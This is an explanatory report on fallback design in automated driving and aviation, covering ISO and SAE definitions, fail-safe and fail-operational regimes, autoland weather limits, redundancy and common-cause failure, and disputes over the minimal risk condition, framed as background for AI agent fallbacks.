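# Minimal risk conditions and degraded modes in automated driving and aviation, and what they teach about fallbacks for AI agents

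## What a fallback is, and why cars and aircraft need different ones

A fallback is what a system does, or who takes over, when the system can no longer perform its task as designed. If a self-driving car loses a radar sensor on a city street, it can usually stop and wait. An airliner that loses an airspeed sensor over the ocean has to keep flying, because its wings hold it up only while it moves through the air. The pilots must rely on the instruments that still work until they reach a runway, which may be hours away.

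Car engineers can treat a stop as the natural end of almost any breakdown, and they argue mainly about where the car should stop and how it gets there. Aircraft designers have to plan for the rest of the flight, so airliners carry spare sensors and computers, and their control systems have degraded modes, which are defined ways of operating with reduced capability or protection.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, for instance by editing files, sending email or placing orders. It also meets situations its developers did not design it for, and someone has to decide beforehand whether it should then stop, continue with fewer powers, pass the work to another system or call a person. This report compares agents with aircraft and automated cars because engineers in those fields have already written rules for that choice, and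 investigators have recorded how the rules fail.

### Broken parts, and working parts that get it wrong

*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's standard known as ISO 26262, defines the terms carmakers use for breakdowns. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, and a failure occurs when the fault stops the component from behaving as intended. A hairline crack in a radar's circuit board is a fault, and the radar fails when the crack opens and the readings stop. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by a system malfunction, where harm means injury to people or damage to their health. The radar's failure creates a hazard, which is that the car may not brake for a stationary lorry. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the same hazard carries a very different risk in a car park and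 on a motorway.

Engineers can often build a test for a fault. In an example from ISO, a system compares the readings of two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state, in which it poses no unreasonable risk.

A car can also be dangerous while every part of it works. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, calls this functional insufficiency, meaning that the specification left something out or the technology is not good enough for the situation. For example, a car cannot respond properly to an uncommon road sign that its designers left out of the specification, and a sensor with too short a range detects an obstacle too late. ISO (2022) describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign beside a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstance that exposes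 the insufficiency is called the triggering condition. To cover such cases, ISO had to change its older definition of a hazard, replacing the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

ISO accepts that these could be read as design faults, but keeps the two apart because the remedies differ. ISO 26262 starts from the assumption that the intended function is safe, and engineers who follow it look for departures from that function. The distinction matters for fallbacks because some failures are much easier to detect than others. A simple check will detect a dead radar, which stops sending data. Software that mistakes a lorry for an overhead sign still delivers its answer on time and in the right format, so the car drives on. ISO considers this problem particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. Most of the hard cases for a fallback are of this kind, because no part is broken and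 nothing obvious prompts the system to fall back.

Both standards aim for the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", so engineers can't calculate the threshold from the hardware. Whether it is good enough for a car to stop in a traffic lane depends partly on what the public will accept.

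### Who must act when the system cannot

The usual terms for automated driving come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the industry cites as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, prepared it jointly with ISO.

The other terms depend on the dynamic driving task, which is everything that driving requires from moment to moment, including steering, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning a lane change and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer designed its system to work, which may cover roads, weather, speeds and times of day. One SAE International example is a vehicle that operates only on a particular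 military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

Most domains have less clear boundaries than a military base. For example, a motorway system that requires clearly visible lane markings can continue over a short stretch of faded paint by using a digital map or following the car in front. Over a longer stretch, it has to ask the person in the driver's seat to drive. SAE International leaves it to the system to determine when a temporary change in conditions calls for a fallback, and the system can start one too early or too late.

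SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The most useful distinction between Levels 2, 3 and 4 is who must act when the system cannot.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who must act when the system cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person on standby, usually after a request from the system |
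| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

At level 2 the driver never stops driving in the full sense. The system holds the lane and the distance, and the driver supervises it and corrects its mistakes. From level 3 upwards the hardware and software do the whole driving task, and SAE International calls them an automated driving system. (Level 5 works like level 4 without the limited domain.)

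At level 3, the person on standby, whom SAE International calls the fallback-ready user, need not supervise the system but must be receptive to a request to take over, much as someone can notice a telephone ringing without watching it. If a radar fails and the car can no longer reliably detect objects in its path, it issues a request to intervene, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds while the person takes the wheel. The person must also react, with or without a request, to failures that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

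At level 4 the same person is a passenger and may be asleep. When the motorway ends, the car may suggest that they drive the rest of the way. If they do not respond, the car performs the fallback itself.

These levels reflect what the manufacturer intends. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish a system's level from the outside. A level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the designated fallback. A level 3 car that can pull over by itself wherever there is a free shoulder remains at level 3, because there is no guarantee that it can do so everywhere in its domain. A level therefore shows which person or system the designers rely on as the fallback, but not whether that reliance is justified.

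SAE International and ISO also differ on what triggers a fallback. SAE lists two triggers, a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably and departure from the operational design domain. ISO adds the detection of a functional insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behaviour, and mentions a sensor blocked by ice as a case that can require the driver to respond. ISO's wider definition fits the hard cases better, but it relies heavily on detection. A car that misreads the road without any sign of trouble will not fall back, whatever its level of automation, unless a monitor catches the error. A monitor is a component that watches a system and triggers the fallback, and it can miss errors too.

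### Stop, carry on with less, switch, or hand over

Designers can choose from four kinds of fallback, and they often chain several together. For example, the level 3 car with the broken radar keeps driving at lower speed so that it can hand over to the driver. For each kind, we should ask what must be true for it to work, how it fails, and who bears the risk.

One fallback is to stop. In an example from SAE International, a driverless car in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, drives to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The car has then reached a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped condition that need not be safe. To reach the shoulder, the car must still be able to steer, brake and perceive enough of its surroundings to find a gap in the traffic, and it must have somewhere to go. If it lacks any of these, it may stop in its path, which also counts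 as a minimal risk condition. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous because the car becomes an obstacle to other traffic. This puts its passengers at risk, along with the drivers behind them, who did not choose that risk. For an aeroplane, the nearest equivalent to stopping is to land at the closest suitable airport, and landing demands more of the aircraft and its crew than cruising does.

When a car keeps driving with reduced capability, engineers call it limp-home mode. SAE International describes a level 4 car whose faulty brake caliper makes it pull to the left whenever it brakes. The system corrects the steering and continues with restricted speed or manoeuvres until the car can stop for good. A car needs this mode only until it can stop, but an aircraft may have to fly in a reduced mode until it lands. The remaining capability must be enough for the remaining task, and whoever is in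 charge must know what has been lost. Either condition can fail without anyone noticing, as when the weather becomes worse than the reduced system can handle, or when a pilot relies on a protection that the computers dropped some minutes earlier. The people on board bear most of the risk, and passengers may never learn that the system was running with reduced capability.

A good enough backup lets a system keep its full function. In two examples from SAE International, a car switches to a second power source or a redundant computer and uses it to reach a stop. An aircraft needs its backups to finish the flight, which changes how many it must carry. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system can't tell which from the disagreement alone. That is enough for a system that can shut down, like the one with the temperature sensors. A system that must keep running needs a way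 to tell which reading to trust, often a third sensor so that two can outvote the one that is wrong.

Redundant parts help only to the extent that they are independent. ISO calls it a common cause failure when a single cause makes several parts fail at once, and a common mode failure when those parts also fail in the same way. If both temperature sensors drift by similar amounts, the difference between them stays below 5 °C even though both readings are wrong. Two processors that run the same calculation in parallel will also agree if they make the same error. A second copy of the same software does not protect against a functional insufficiency, because given the same input it will mistake the same road sign for a car. Every vehicle of that design shares the error, so everyone who travels in one is at risk.

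Handing over to a person is the easiest fallback to install and the one that depends most on someone else. The person must be present, qualified and awake, they need enough time to understand what is happening, and the vehicle must still respond to them. The handover fails when any of these conditions is missing, or when the person takes over in time but does the wrong thing. SAE International allows for the first kind of failure with a failure mitigation strategy, a vehicle function separate from the automated driving system. If the user of a level 3 car fails for a prolonged time to answer the request to take over, or if a catastrophic event disables the automated system, this function brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air if its pilots do not respond. In both vehicles, the handover transfers the risk to the person along with the task. The level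 3 user becomes the driver on taking over, in a situation they did not create and had no duty to monitor.

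## Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational systems

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it stops after a fault, fail-degraded if it continues with reduced capability, and fail-operational if it continues as before. They use these terms often but don't agree on what they mean. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) lists 22 publications on automated vehicles that use such terms without defining them. ISO's two road-vehicle standards and SAE International's J3016 don't define them either.

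Authors who define these terms contradict one another. Some reserve "fail-operational" for a system that keeps its full function after a fault. Others apply it to a system that keeps only a core function, for just long enough to reach a defined state such as a stop at the roadside. A supplier could therefore sell a steering unit as fail-operational because the car can still pull over after a fault, while the carmaker buying it expects the car to finish the journey. "Fail-safe" usually describes a system that moves to a defined state after a fault, but safety researchers Möller and Hansson use it for a system "designed not to fail" and call the usual kind "safe fail".

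"Fail-safe" has another meaning in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, bases its rules on a "fail-safe design concept". In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), this means assuming that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and designing the aeroplane so that no such failure is catastrophic. A fail-safe airliner therefore usually has to keep working after a failure, whereas a fail-safe steering motor in a car switches itself off.

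### Safe state, function and performance

Stolte and colleagues separate the terms by asking whether a system with a fault is still safe, whether it still does its job, and how well it does it. They define a safe state as any state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, whereas ISO 26262 uses the term only for an operating mode after a failure. By their definition, a car driving normally is in a safe state but a stopped car may not be, so a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state.

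A system's functionality is what it does, and its performance is how well it does it. A steering system's function is to set the angle of the wheels, and its performance includes how far and how hard it can turn them. Nominal performance is the level engineers expect from a fault-free system. Available performance is the level that remains at a given moment.

The letter f stands for a combination of faults that are present together, which may be a single fault. The operability of the system, o(f), then takes one of three values:

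- 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function
- 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function
- −1 otherwise

Adding the comparison between available and nominal performance gives five regimes.

| Regime | Fault present? | o(f) | Available performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | 1 | Nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | Nominal or better |
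| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | None, because the system has given up its function |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | Irrelevant, because the system is not in a safe state |

A system can keep working after a fault and still be fail-unsafe. For example, a car that loses half its braking force and keeps driving at motorway speed is fail-unsafe, even though its brakes still partly work. To be fail-degraded, it has to slow down enough for the remaining braking force to be sufficient.

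A regime describes a system only for a stated combination of faults. "This steering is fail-operational" is incomplete without a condition such as "if either motor fails". A system with 20 possible faults has 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations of them. Car engineers commonly assume one fault at a time, which cuts the list to 20, but then the label doesn't cover two faults at once. Even under that assumption, one fault that the designers missed is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system. Stolte and colleagues concede that knowing every combination is "challenging to say the least". They also question whether engineers can divide the faults of a real, complex system into a neat list at all, and nobody had validated the definitions in series production when they published.

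### One fail-safe motor, three different cars

Whether a state is safe also depends on the systems around it. Stolte and colleagues show this with steer-by-wire, in which an electronic controller sets the angle of the road wheels with no mechanical link to a steering wheel. The controller works out how much torque the steering needs and divides it between two motors, A and B, which push on the same steering rack. When motor A detects a fault in itself, it stops performing its function and goes torque-free, a defined condition in which it pushes in neither direction.

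The original example uses symbols, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the specification requires 8 newton metres of torque, and a car with less than 4 can't steer safely.

One car's steering has two motors, each able to supply 8 newton metres. If motor A fails, motor B can still supply everything the specification demands, so the steering as a whole is fail-operational. It doesn't matter that the two motors together could have supplied 16 newton metres, because the steering is judged against its nominal performance, not its maximum.

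In a second car, each motor can supply 5 newton metres, so the steering has 5 left after the fault. This is below the nominal 8 but above the safe minimum of 4. The steering is therefore fail-degraded, and the driving software has to account for the lower limit by avoiding manoeuvres that need more torque.

In a third car, motor A can supply 6 newton metres and motor B only 3. Together they meet the specification, but if motor A fails, the remaining 3 newton metres are too little to steer safely, so the steering is fail-unsafe.

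Motor A does the same thing in all three cars, so its designers can't tell whether going torque-free is safe unless they know what motor B can do. The first car's label doesn't cover the failure of both motors, which would leave the car without steering and, at speed, fail-unsafe. Both motors also depend on one controller, which Stolte and colleagues assume to be fail-operational for their example. Without that assumption, a single fault in the controller could disable two healthy motors.

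They apply the same reasoning to a whole level 4 vehicle. In their design, the main driving software continually plans both a normal route and an emergency path that ends in a stop. A separate system called Safe Halt can take over the emergency path, using its own obstacle detection to avoid collisions. A selector decides which of the two plans the car follows. If the main software breaks down so badly that it can't keep the car safe, its operability is −1. The selector then switches to Safe Halt, the car stops, and the operability of the whole automated driving system is 0. A fail-safe system can therefore contain a fail-unsafe component, as long as the selector keeps working.

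This result depends on the car being in a safe state where it stops. Stolte and colleagues say that proving this for a given operational design domain needs further research. Other road users are neighbouring systems too, and they may have to brake or steer around a car that pulls over.

### Landing in fog

Automatic landing is a good test of these terms because regulators set a weather limit for each kind of system. They measure fog by runway visual range, roughly how far a pilot can see along the runway. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) cover Category III landings, where this range is below 1,000 feet.

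A fail-passive landing system can fail without significantly changing the aircraft's flight path or attitude. The autopilot may disconnect, but the aircraft keeps flying steadily. The pilots must then normally go around (climb away and either try again or divert), unless they judge it safer to continue. Because the system can't finish the landing after a fault, the crew uses a decision height, usually no lower than 50 feet. By that height, they must see enough to verify that the aircraft will touch down in the right part of the runway. The visibility that the FAA accepts for these landings is enough for that check, but not for landing by eye without guidance.

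In Stolte and colleagues' terms, fail-passive autoland is fail-safe because it gives up its function and leaves the aircraft in a defined condition. That condition is safe only because a crew is on board and the aeroplane can still climb. The FAA expects manufacturers to show that a safe go-around is possible from any altitude down to touchdown.

A fail-operational landing system can still complete the landing after any single component fails. One typical arrangement has two fail-passive autopilots, each with two channels, so one autopilot can finish the landing if the other fails. Another has three autopilots, so if one fails, the remaining two can still check each other.

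The crew's response to a fault depends on the alert height, which the airline sets with FAA approval at 200 feet or lower. If a redundant part fails above the alert height, the crew must abandon the approach, even though the rest of the system could probably land the aircraft. If it fails below that height, the aircraft must be able to touch down safely on the remaining equipment, and the crew can continue the landing. They can do so without seeing the runway if the aircraft has an approved system that also steers along the runway after touchdown.

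This difference comes from how long the aircraft must depend on the remaining autopilot. An airliner descending at 12 feet per second covers the last 200 feet in about 17 seconds. If the autopilot fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails in that time is about 1 in 2 million. Higher up, the aircraft would depend on it for longer, and going around is easy. A designer therefore has to define the regime by the phase of flight in which faults occur as well as by the combination of faults.

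The first fault also removes the system's protection against a second. EASA (2022), the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires a fail-operational system that has lost that capability to continue as a fail-passive one. The aeroplane lands as it would have without the fault, but a second fault would end the automatic landing. EASA requires the probability of losing the whole landing system below the alert height to be extremely remote, and asks designers to take special care that redundant parts can't all disengage at once.

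If a fail-operational landing system loses a part before the approach, the crew can plan a fail-passive landing instead. The FAA does not intend crews to make that switch during the approach, because they chose their weather limits for the more capable system and the two systems have different limits. The FAA sets separate limits for the touchdown zone, the middle of the runway and the far end, where the aircraft slows down.

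| Landing system | Rollout system | Touchdown zone (feet) | Middle (feet) | Far end (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-passive | Any approved type | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| Fail-operational | Fail-passive | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Fail-operational | Fail-operational | 300 | 300 | 300 |

An airliner landing at 70 metres per second covers 300 feet (about 90 metres) in a little over a second, so a pilot who can see only that far has almost no time to correct the system's errors. The most redundant equipment therefore allows landings in fog so thick that the pilots would be of little use as a fallback during touchdown.

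### The price of staying operational

The FAA sets lower probability limits for failures with worse consequences. Major failures, which significantly reduce safety margins, must have an average probability of about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. For hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, the limit is about 1 in 10 million. Catastrophic failures, which cause multiple deaths and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", or about 1 in a billion. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year for 25 years would have a one in ten chance of experiencing a particular catastrophic failure.

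The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure comes from a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of 1 in 10 million for all systems together. Analysing every hazard to show that the total met the target proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion. The figure therefore rests on round numbers, and the FAA treats calculations against it as support for engineering judgment, not as a replacement.

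Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure would happen less than once in a billion hours. Any function that the aircraft can't do without therefore needs redundancy.

Redundancy can help much less when one cause can disable both channels. Suppose that each of two channels fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are completely independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a shared power supply. Those failures alone occur at a rate of 1% × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million per hour, so both channels fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

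Written generally, with λ for the failure rate of one channel and β for the share of its failures that also disable the other, the rate at which both fail is approximately

βλ + ((1 − β)λ)²

In this example, the first term is a hundred times larger than the second. A third identical channel would shrink the second term to about 1 in a trillion, but if the shared causes disable all three channels, the total stays at 1 in a million. To get near 1 in a billion, the designers would have to cut the shared causes from 1 failure in 100 to 1 in 100,000. They would do better to spend money on separating the channels than on adding more.

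The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one fluid leak can disable both channels, the FAA counts them as one channel for that failure, and the calculation of 1 in 100 million no longer applies. Its list of common causes includes fires, the loss of a power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

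Redundancy can also disappear unnoticed, because a broken backup can look the same as a working one until someone needs it. The FAA calls this a latent failure, and expects manufacturers to eliminate such failures where practical and otherwise to limit how long they can last. One method it accepts for limiting them is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails on average once in 10,000 hours would then need a check at least every 10 hours. After 1,000 hours without a check, there would be nearly a 10% chance that it had already failed.

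Designers can reduce costs by requiring less of the system after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that the redundancy a level 4 car needs depends on what the car must still be able to do after a fault, as well as on the fault itself. A car that has to continue driving at reduced capability may need different hardware from one that only has to stop. They also check each direction around the car separately, since a car can keep enough sensing overall and still be unable to see to one side. In their computer model, removing parts alone offered little scope for savings, while moving and merging functions produced more designs that still met the safety requirements. The best of these cut lifetime costs by 5.55%. The model uses made-up parameters, so the percentage is weak evidence about any real car, but their argument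 about what the car must still do does not depend on it.

### When every channel has the same wrong picture

These calculations all start with a fault. When a car's software mistakes a lorry for an overhead sign, there is no fault to put into o(f), so under these definitions the car would count as operational until it hit the lorry. Stolte and colleagues assume that a fault-free system can always stay in a safe state, and they acknowledge that their regimes presuppose a sufficient specification and a full account of the technology's limits.

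Copies of the same software share the mistake, so β in the formula above is 1 and the set has the same error rate as one channel, however many channels there are. Voting can make matters worse, because three channels that agree on a wrong answer look like strong confirmation, and a system set to fall back when channels disagree will not do so.

Different kinds of sensor do better, since fog may blind a camera but leave a radar working. How much better depends on whether they fail in different circumstances, and Ferreira and Fallahi warn against treating overlapping sensors as statistically independent. The channels can also share a mistake in how their data is interpreted. If the same software interprets both the camera and the radar, or if the designers never considered a lorry lying on its side, the system can still draw the wrong conclusion from the extra sensor's correct data.

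The FAA addresses shared mistakes through what it calls development assurance rather than by multiplying probabilities, because it recognises that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. Manufacturers have to follow a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and software, and the process is more rigorous where the consequences of failure are more severe. This makes shared mistakes less likely, but it doesn't give the aircraft a way to notice one in flight.

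The Safe Halt design has the same gap. Its obstacle detection is independent of the main driving software, so it might see the lorry that the main software has misread. But the selector switches plans according to the health of the car's subsystems. If the main software misread the road while running normally, it would still report a healthy status, and the selector would keep following its plan.

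## The minimal risk condition: definitions and disputes

The Safe Halt design, like almost all fallbacks for automated cars, ends with the car stopped. Engineers disagree about who must bring the car to this minimal risk condition, how much risk the stop must remove, and whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane qualifies.

Other bodies have copied or adapted SAE International's definition of the minimal risk condition. J3016 defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a user or an automated driving system may reach by performing the fallback, "in order to reduce the risk of a crash", when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". SAE added "stable, stopped" in 2021. The 2018 edition had only "a condition", as does the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019).

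The word "reduce" implies a comparison, and SAE doesn't state with what, though the obvious one is with driving on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car with a failed radar has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing if it drives on for ten minutes, 1 in 5,000 if it waits in its lane until help arrives, and 1 in 50,000 if it waits on the shoulder. Stopping in the lane meets the definition because it cuts the risk to a fifth, even though it is ten times as dangerous as stopping on the shoulder. If the public accepts a risk of no more than 1 in 20,000, the car in the lane isn't in a safe state.

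SAE sets no rule about where the car should stop either. It notes that the stop will vary with the failure, the operational design domain and the conditions at the time. The car may halt in its current path, leave the traffic lanes or drive back to a depot. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium pointed out in 2019 that the definition contained no acceptance criteria, and SAE's 2021 edition didn't add any. The consortium divided stops into "park vehicle", outside the traffic lanes, and "stop-in-path". It preferred parking, but accepted a stop in the path when, for example, an axle breaks, a flood blocks the road or redundant sensors give conflicting readings. It asked standards bodies to work out when a car should stop where it is rather than keep trying to park.

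Whether a stop counts as a minimal risk condition can depend on which part of the car performed it. If the driving system can no longer rely on its sensors and brakes to a halt in the lane, the car has reached a minimal risk condition. If the driving system's computer fails and the separate failure mitigation function stops the car in the same spot, it has not. An engineer can learn from the label which component stopped the car, but the hazard to traffic behind is the same in both cases.

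### How the vocabularies differ

The British standards body BSI started with a stricter definition and then relaxed it. Its *Minimal risk condition* (2023) lists all five versions. The January 2020 version described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June 2020 BSI had adopted SAE's "reduce" and added the requirement of a stable stop. A car that stops in its lane when it could have reached the shoulder would fail the first version, because it hasn't minimised the likelihood of a collision, but would pass every later one.

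In 2022 BSI widened its definition by replacing "crash" with "collision or other loss", which leaves room for harm without an impact, such as a passenger falling ill in a stranded car. Unlike SAE, BSI has never included trips that "should not" continue, only those that "cannot". Its own examples don't quite fit this limit, because they include leaving the operational design domain, and a car that has done so can often keep driving. The one-line consensus in FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, mentions only crashes, but the explanation below it repeats BSI's "collision or other loss".

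BSI also gives examples of how much minimal risk conditions can differ. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed shuttle in a city with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might stop at once. The shuttle can't detect what is ahead, and an immediate stop at low speed is unlikely to surprise anyone.

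Definitions differ on who has to bring the vehicle to a stop, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out. SAE assigns the task to a user or the automated driving system, while ISO 21448 doesn't specify who performs it. The technical report ISO/TR 4804 describes the minimal risk maneuver (the driving that brings the vehicle to the minimal risk condition) as a capability of the automated driving system. Some designs, such as Safe Halt, use a separate system, and Brettin and colleagues accept any system that can perform the maneuver. If only the main driving system can perform it, the car loses its fallback when that system breaks down.

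They also quote a definition in which the maneuver ends in a "safe condition", but avoid the phrase themselves because its meaning depends on the audience.

BSI and SAE contradict each other on whether the maneuver may leave the operational design domain. In its entry on the maneuver, BSI (2023) requires it to stay inside. SAE lets a system operate outside for a short time while it performs the fallback. SAE's rule is more realistic because leaving the domain is one reason for a fallback. For example, a car not designed for snow is already outside its domain when it runs into sudden snow. But the system isn't designed to drive outside its domain, even to a stop. To comply with BSI's rule, designers have to make the car start the maneuver early, while it can still perform it properly.

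Brettin and colleagues describe an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A car reaches roadworks that its driving system can't handle, so a remote operator guides it through. Halfway along, the connection fails and the operator can no longer control the car. The driving system is in a place it wasn't designed for, so the car has no defined fallback. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated onboard system can still bring the car to an adequate minimal risk condition.

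### From the takeover request to the standstill

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) covers the maneuver itself for cars and other light vehicles at levels 3 to 5. SAE gives the example of a level 3 system that drives only in motorway traffic jams. When the traffic clears, the car is about to leave its domain, so it issues a takeover request.

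The system then has to wait for the person. SAE specifies the wait only as "at least several seconds", and a later section covers experiments on how long drivers need. If the person takes the wheel, the trip continues and the car doesn't have to reach a minimal risk condition.

ISO expects the system to start the minimal risk maneuver if nobody responds. A failure in the driving system or the vehicle, or the risk of leaving the operational design domain, can also trigger it. The system shouldn't start it lightly, because it can't return to normal driving by itself once the maneuver has begun. ISO therefore excludes temporary stops inside the domain, such as a pause while conditions change.

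During the maneuver, the car should stop as safely as it can, which is rarely the quickest way. ISO rules out sudden hard braking as the general method and expects the system to keep looking for ways to lower the risk as the car slows. Collision avoidance runs separately at the same time, so the car can still brake hard if something appears in front of it. The car may break traffic rules, for instance by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. The system has to report its status to people inside and outside the car, and in SAE's version of this example it uses hazard lamps.

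The maneuver ends when the car has stopped or a person has taken over, and ISO includes a test for a takeover during the maneuver. After the stop, a function called standstill management holds the car in place. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium adds that this function should work even if the car loses power. A later section covers the separate rules for leaving the stopped state.

ISO sorts the maneuvers by where the car ends up. It sets requirements for two kinds of stop in a traffic lane:

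- In a straight stop (type 1), the system brakes without steering to follow the lane.
- In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay between the lane boundaries. It can find these from a digital map, magnetic markers or crash barriers if the paint is missing.

Stopping in lane and stopping in a straight line look the same on a straight road but differ on a bend. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs about 112 metres to stop. If the road curves with a radius of one kilometre and the car goes straight ahead while braking, it ends up about 6 metres to the side of its original path, which is more than the width of a lane. A system that has lost its steering may have no better option, but one that can still steer can follow the lane as it brakes.

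The third place to stop is the shoulder. ISO includes it in the classification and lets a system change from one type of maneuver to another, but this part of the standard sets requirements only for the two types of lane stop. ISO notes that shoulders exist partly so that emergency vehicles can get past a traffic jam, so a car stopped there may still be in the way.

The ISO standard does not cover how a system detects a problem and decides to start the maneuver, because the industry has "no general agreement" on how to classify the cases. A car that misreads a lorry as an overhead sign does not detect a problem, so the standard does not help in that case.

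Brettin and colleagues go further and argue that a car which simply stops, without analysing its surroundings, hasn't performed a minimal risk maneuver. Stopping this way may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other maneuver. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe. Their result depends on the braking and reaction times they assumed, but it shows that a car can cause a crash while coming to a stable stop, so the end state alone is a poor test of a fallback.

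ISO and SAE also use different names for the stop after an unanswered takeover request. SAE calls it a failure mitigation strategy, which is a function of the vehicle. ISO lists the unanswered request among the events that start a minimal risk maneuver, which is a function of the driving system, but it also copies SAE's definition of failure mitigation, which covers the same event. The car has reached a minimal risk condition only if the stop counts as a minimal risk maneuver, and the difference between level 3 and level 4 depends on this distinction.

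### If any stop will do, level 3 disappears

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar whose work SAE lists among J3016's references, argues on the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that SAE's wording undermines its own levels. His argument has five steps:

1. SAE lets the minimal risk condition vary with the failure, the domain and the circumstances, so the condition is whatever stopped state the system can reach at that moment.
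2. A system that can stop at all always reaches the state that it can reach.
3. SAE calls a system level 4 if it reaches a minimal risk condition itself, without relying on a person.
4. Any system that reliably stops when the person doesn't respond is therefore level 4.
5. The standard example of level 3 is a system that does this. It asks the driver to take over and, if nobody does, stops the car, usually without moving to the shoulder. No systems are left for level 3 to describe.

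SAE could reply that the stop in step 4 is failure mitigation, so the level 3 car never reaches a minimal risk condition by itself. This works only if the vehicle, not the driving system, does the stopping. A manufacturer could then turn a level 3 car into a level 4 car by moving the braking command from one program to another, with no noticeable difference on the road. SAE could also reply that levels record the manufacturer's intent, so a system is level 3 if its maker relies on a person. This preserves level 3 as a label, but buyers could no longer infer from "level 4" that the car stops in a better place.

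The first step is the one to dispute, because SAE may not mean "minimal risk condition" so loosely. Its notes on the definition accept a stop in the current path as a minimal risk condition. Elsewhere, it describes a passenger pulling an emergency lever, after which the system either achieves a minimal risk condition, for instance on a shoulder, or stops in its path, as if these were different outcomes. Walker Smith also observes that the term has one meaning in the definition and often another in use, even within J3016.

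He makes two proposals. One is a ranking of possible stops, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or the entrance of a hospital emergency department. ISO's classes cover the lower end of such a ranking. The other is to split the term in two:

- The attainable minimal risk condition is the state that the car can reach, given the limits of the driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.
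- The expected minimal risk condition is the state that the car should reach, given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, but ignoring those of the driving system.

He tests the distinction on three level 4 cars. All of them stop in an active lane, switch on their hazard lights and call for help.

| Case | What keeps the car from the shoulder | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
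|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | The vehicle | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard or crash makes a narrow road impassable for everyone | The surroundings | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | The driving system | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

In the first two cases, a perfect driving system would have done the same. In the third, the car could still move and the shoulder was free, but the system couldn't see whether the way was clear, so it stopped in the lane. That was the best it could do, but it was still a failure. Walker Smith doesn't think such a failure necessarily makes the design a bad one, since engineers plan for parts to fail, but he doesn't want the definition to hide it. A human driver blinded by the same deer might also stop in the lane, and we'd forgive that, but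 engineers can give a car backup sensors.

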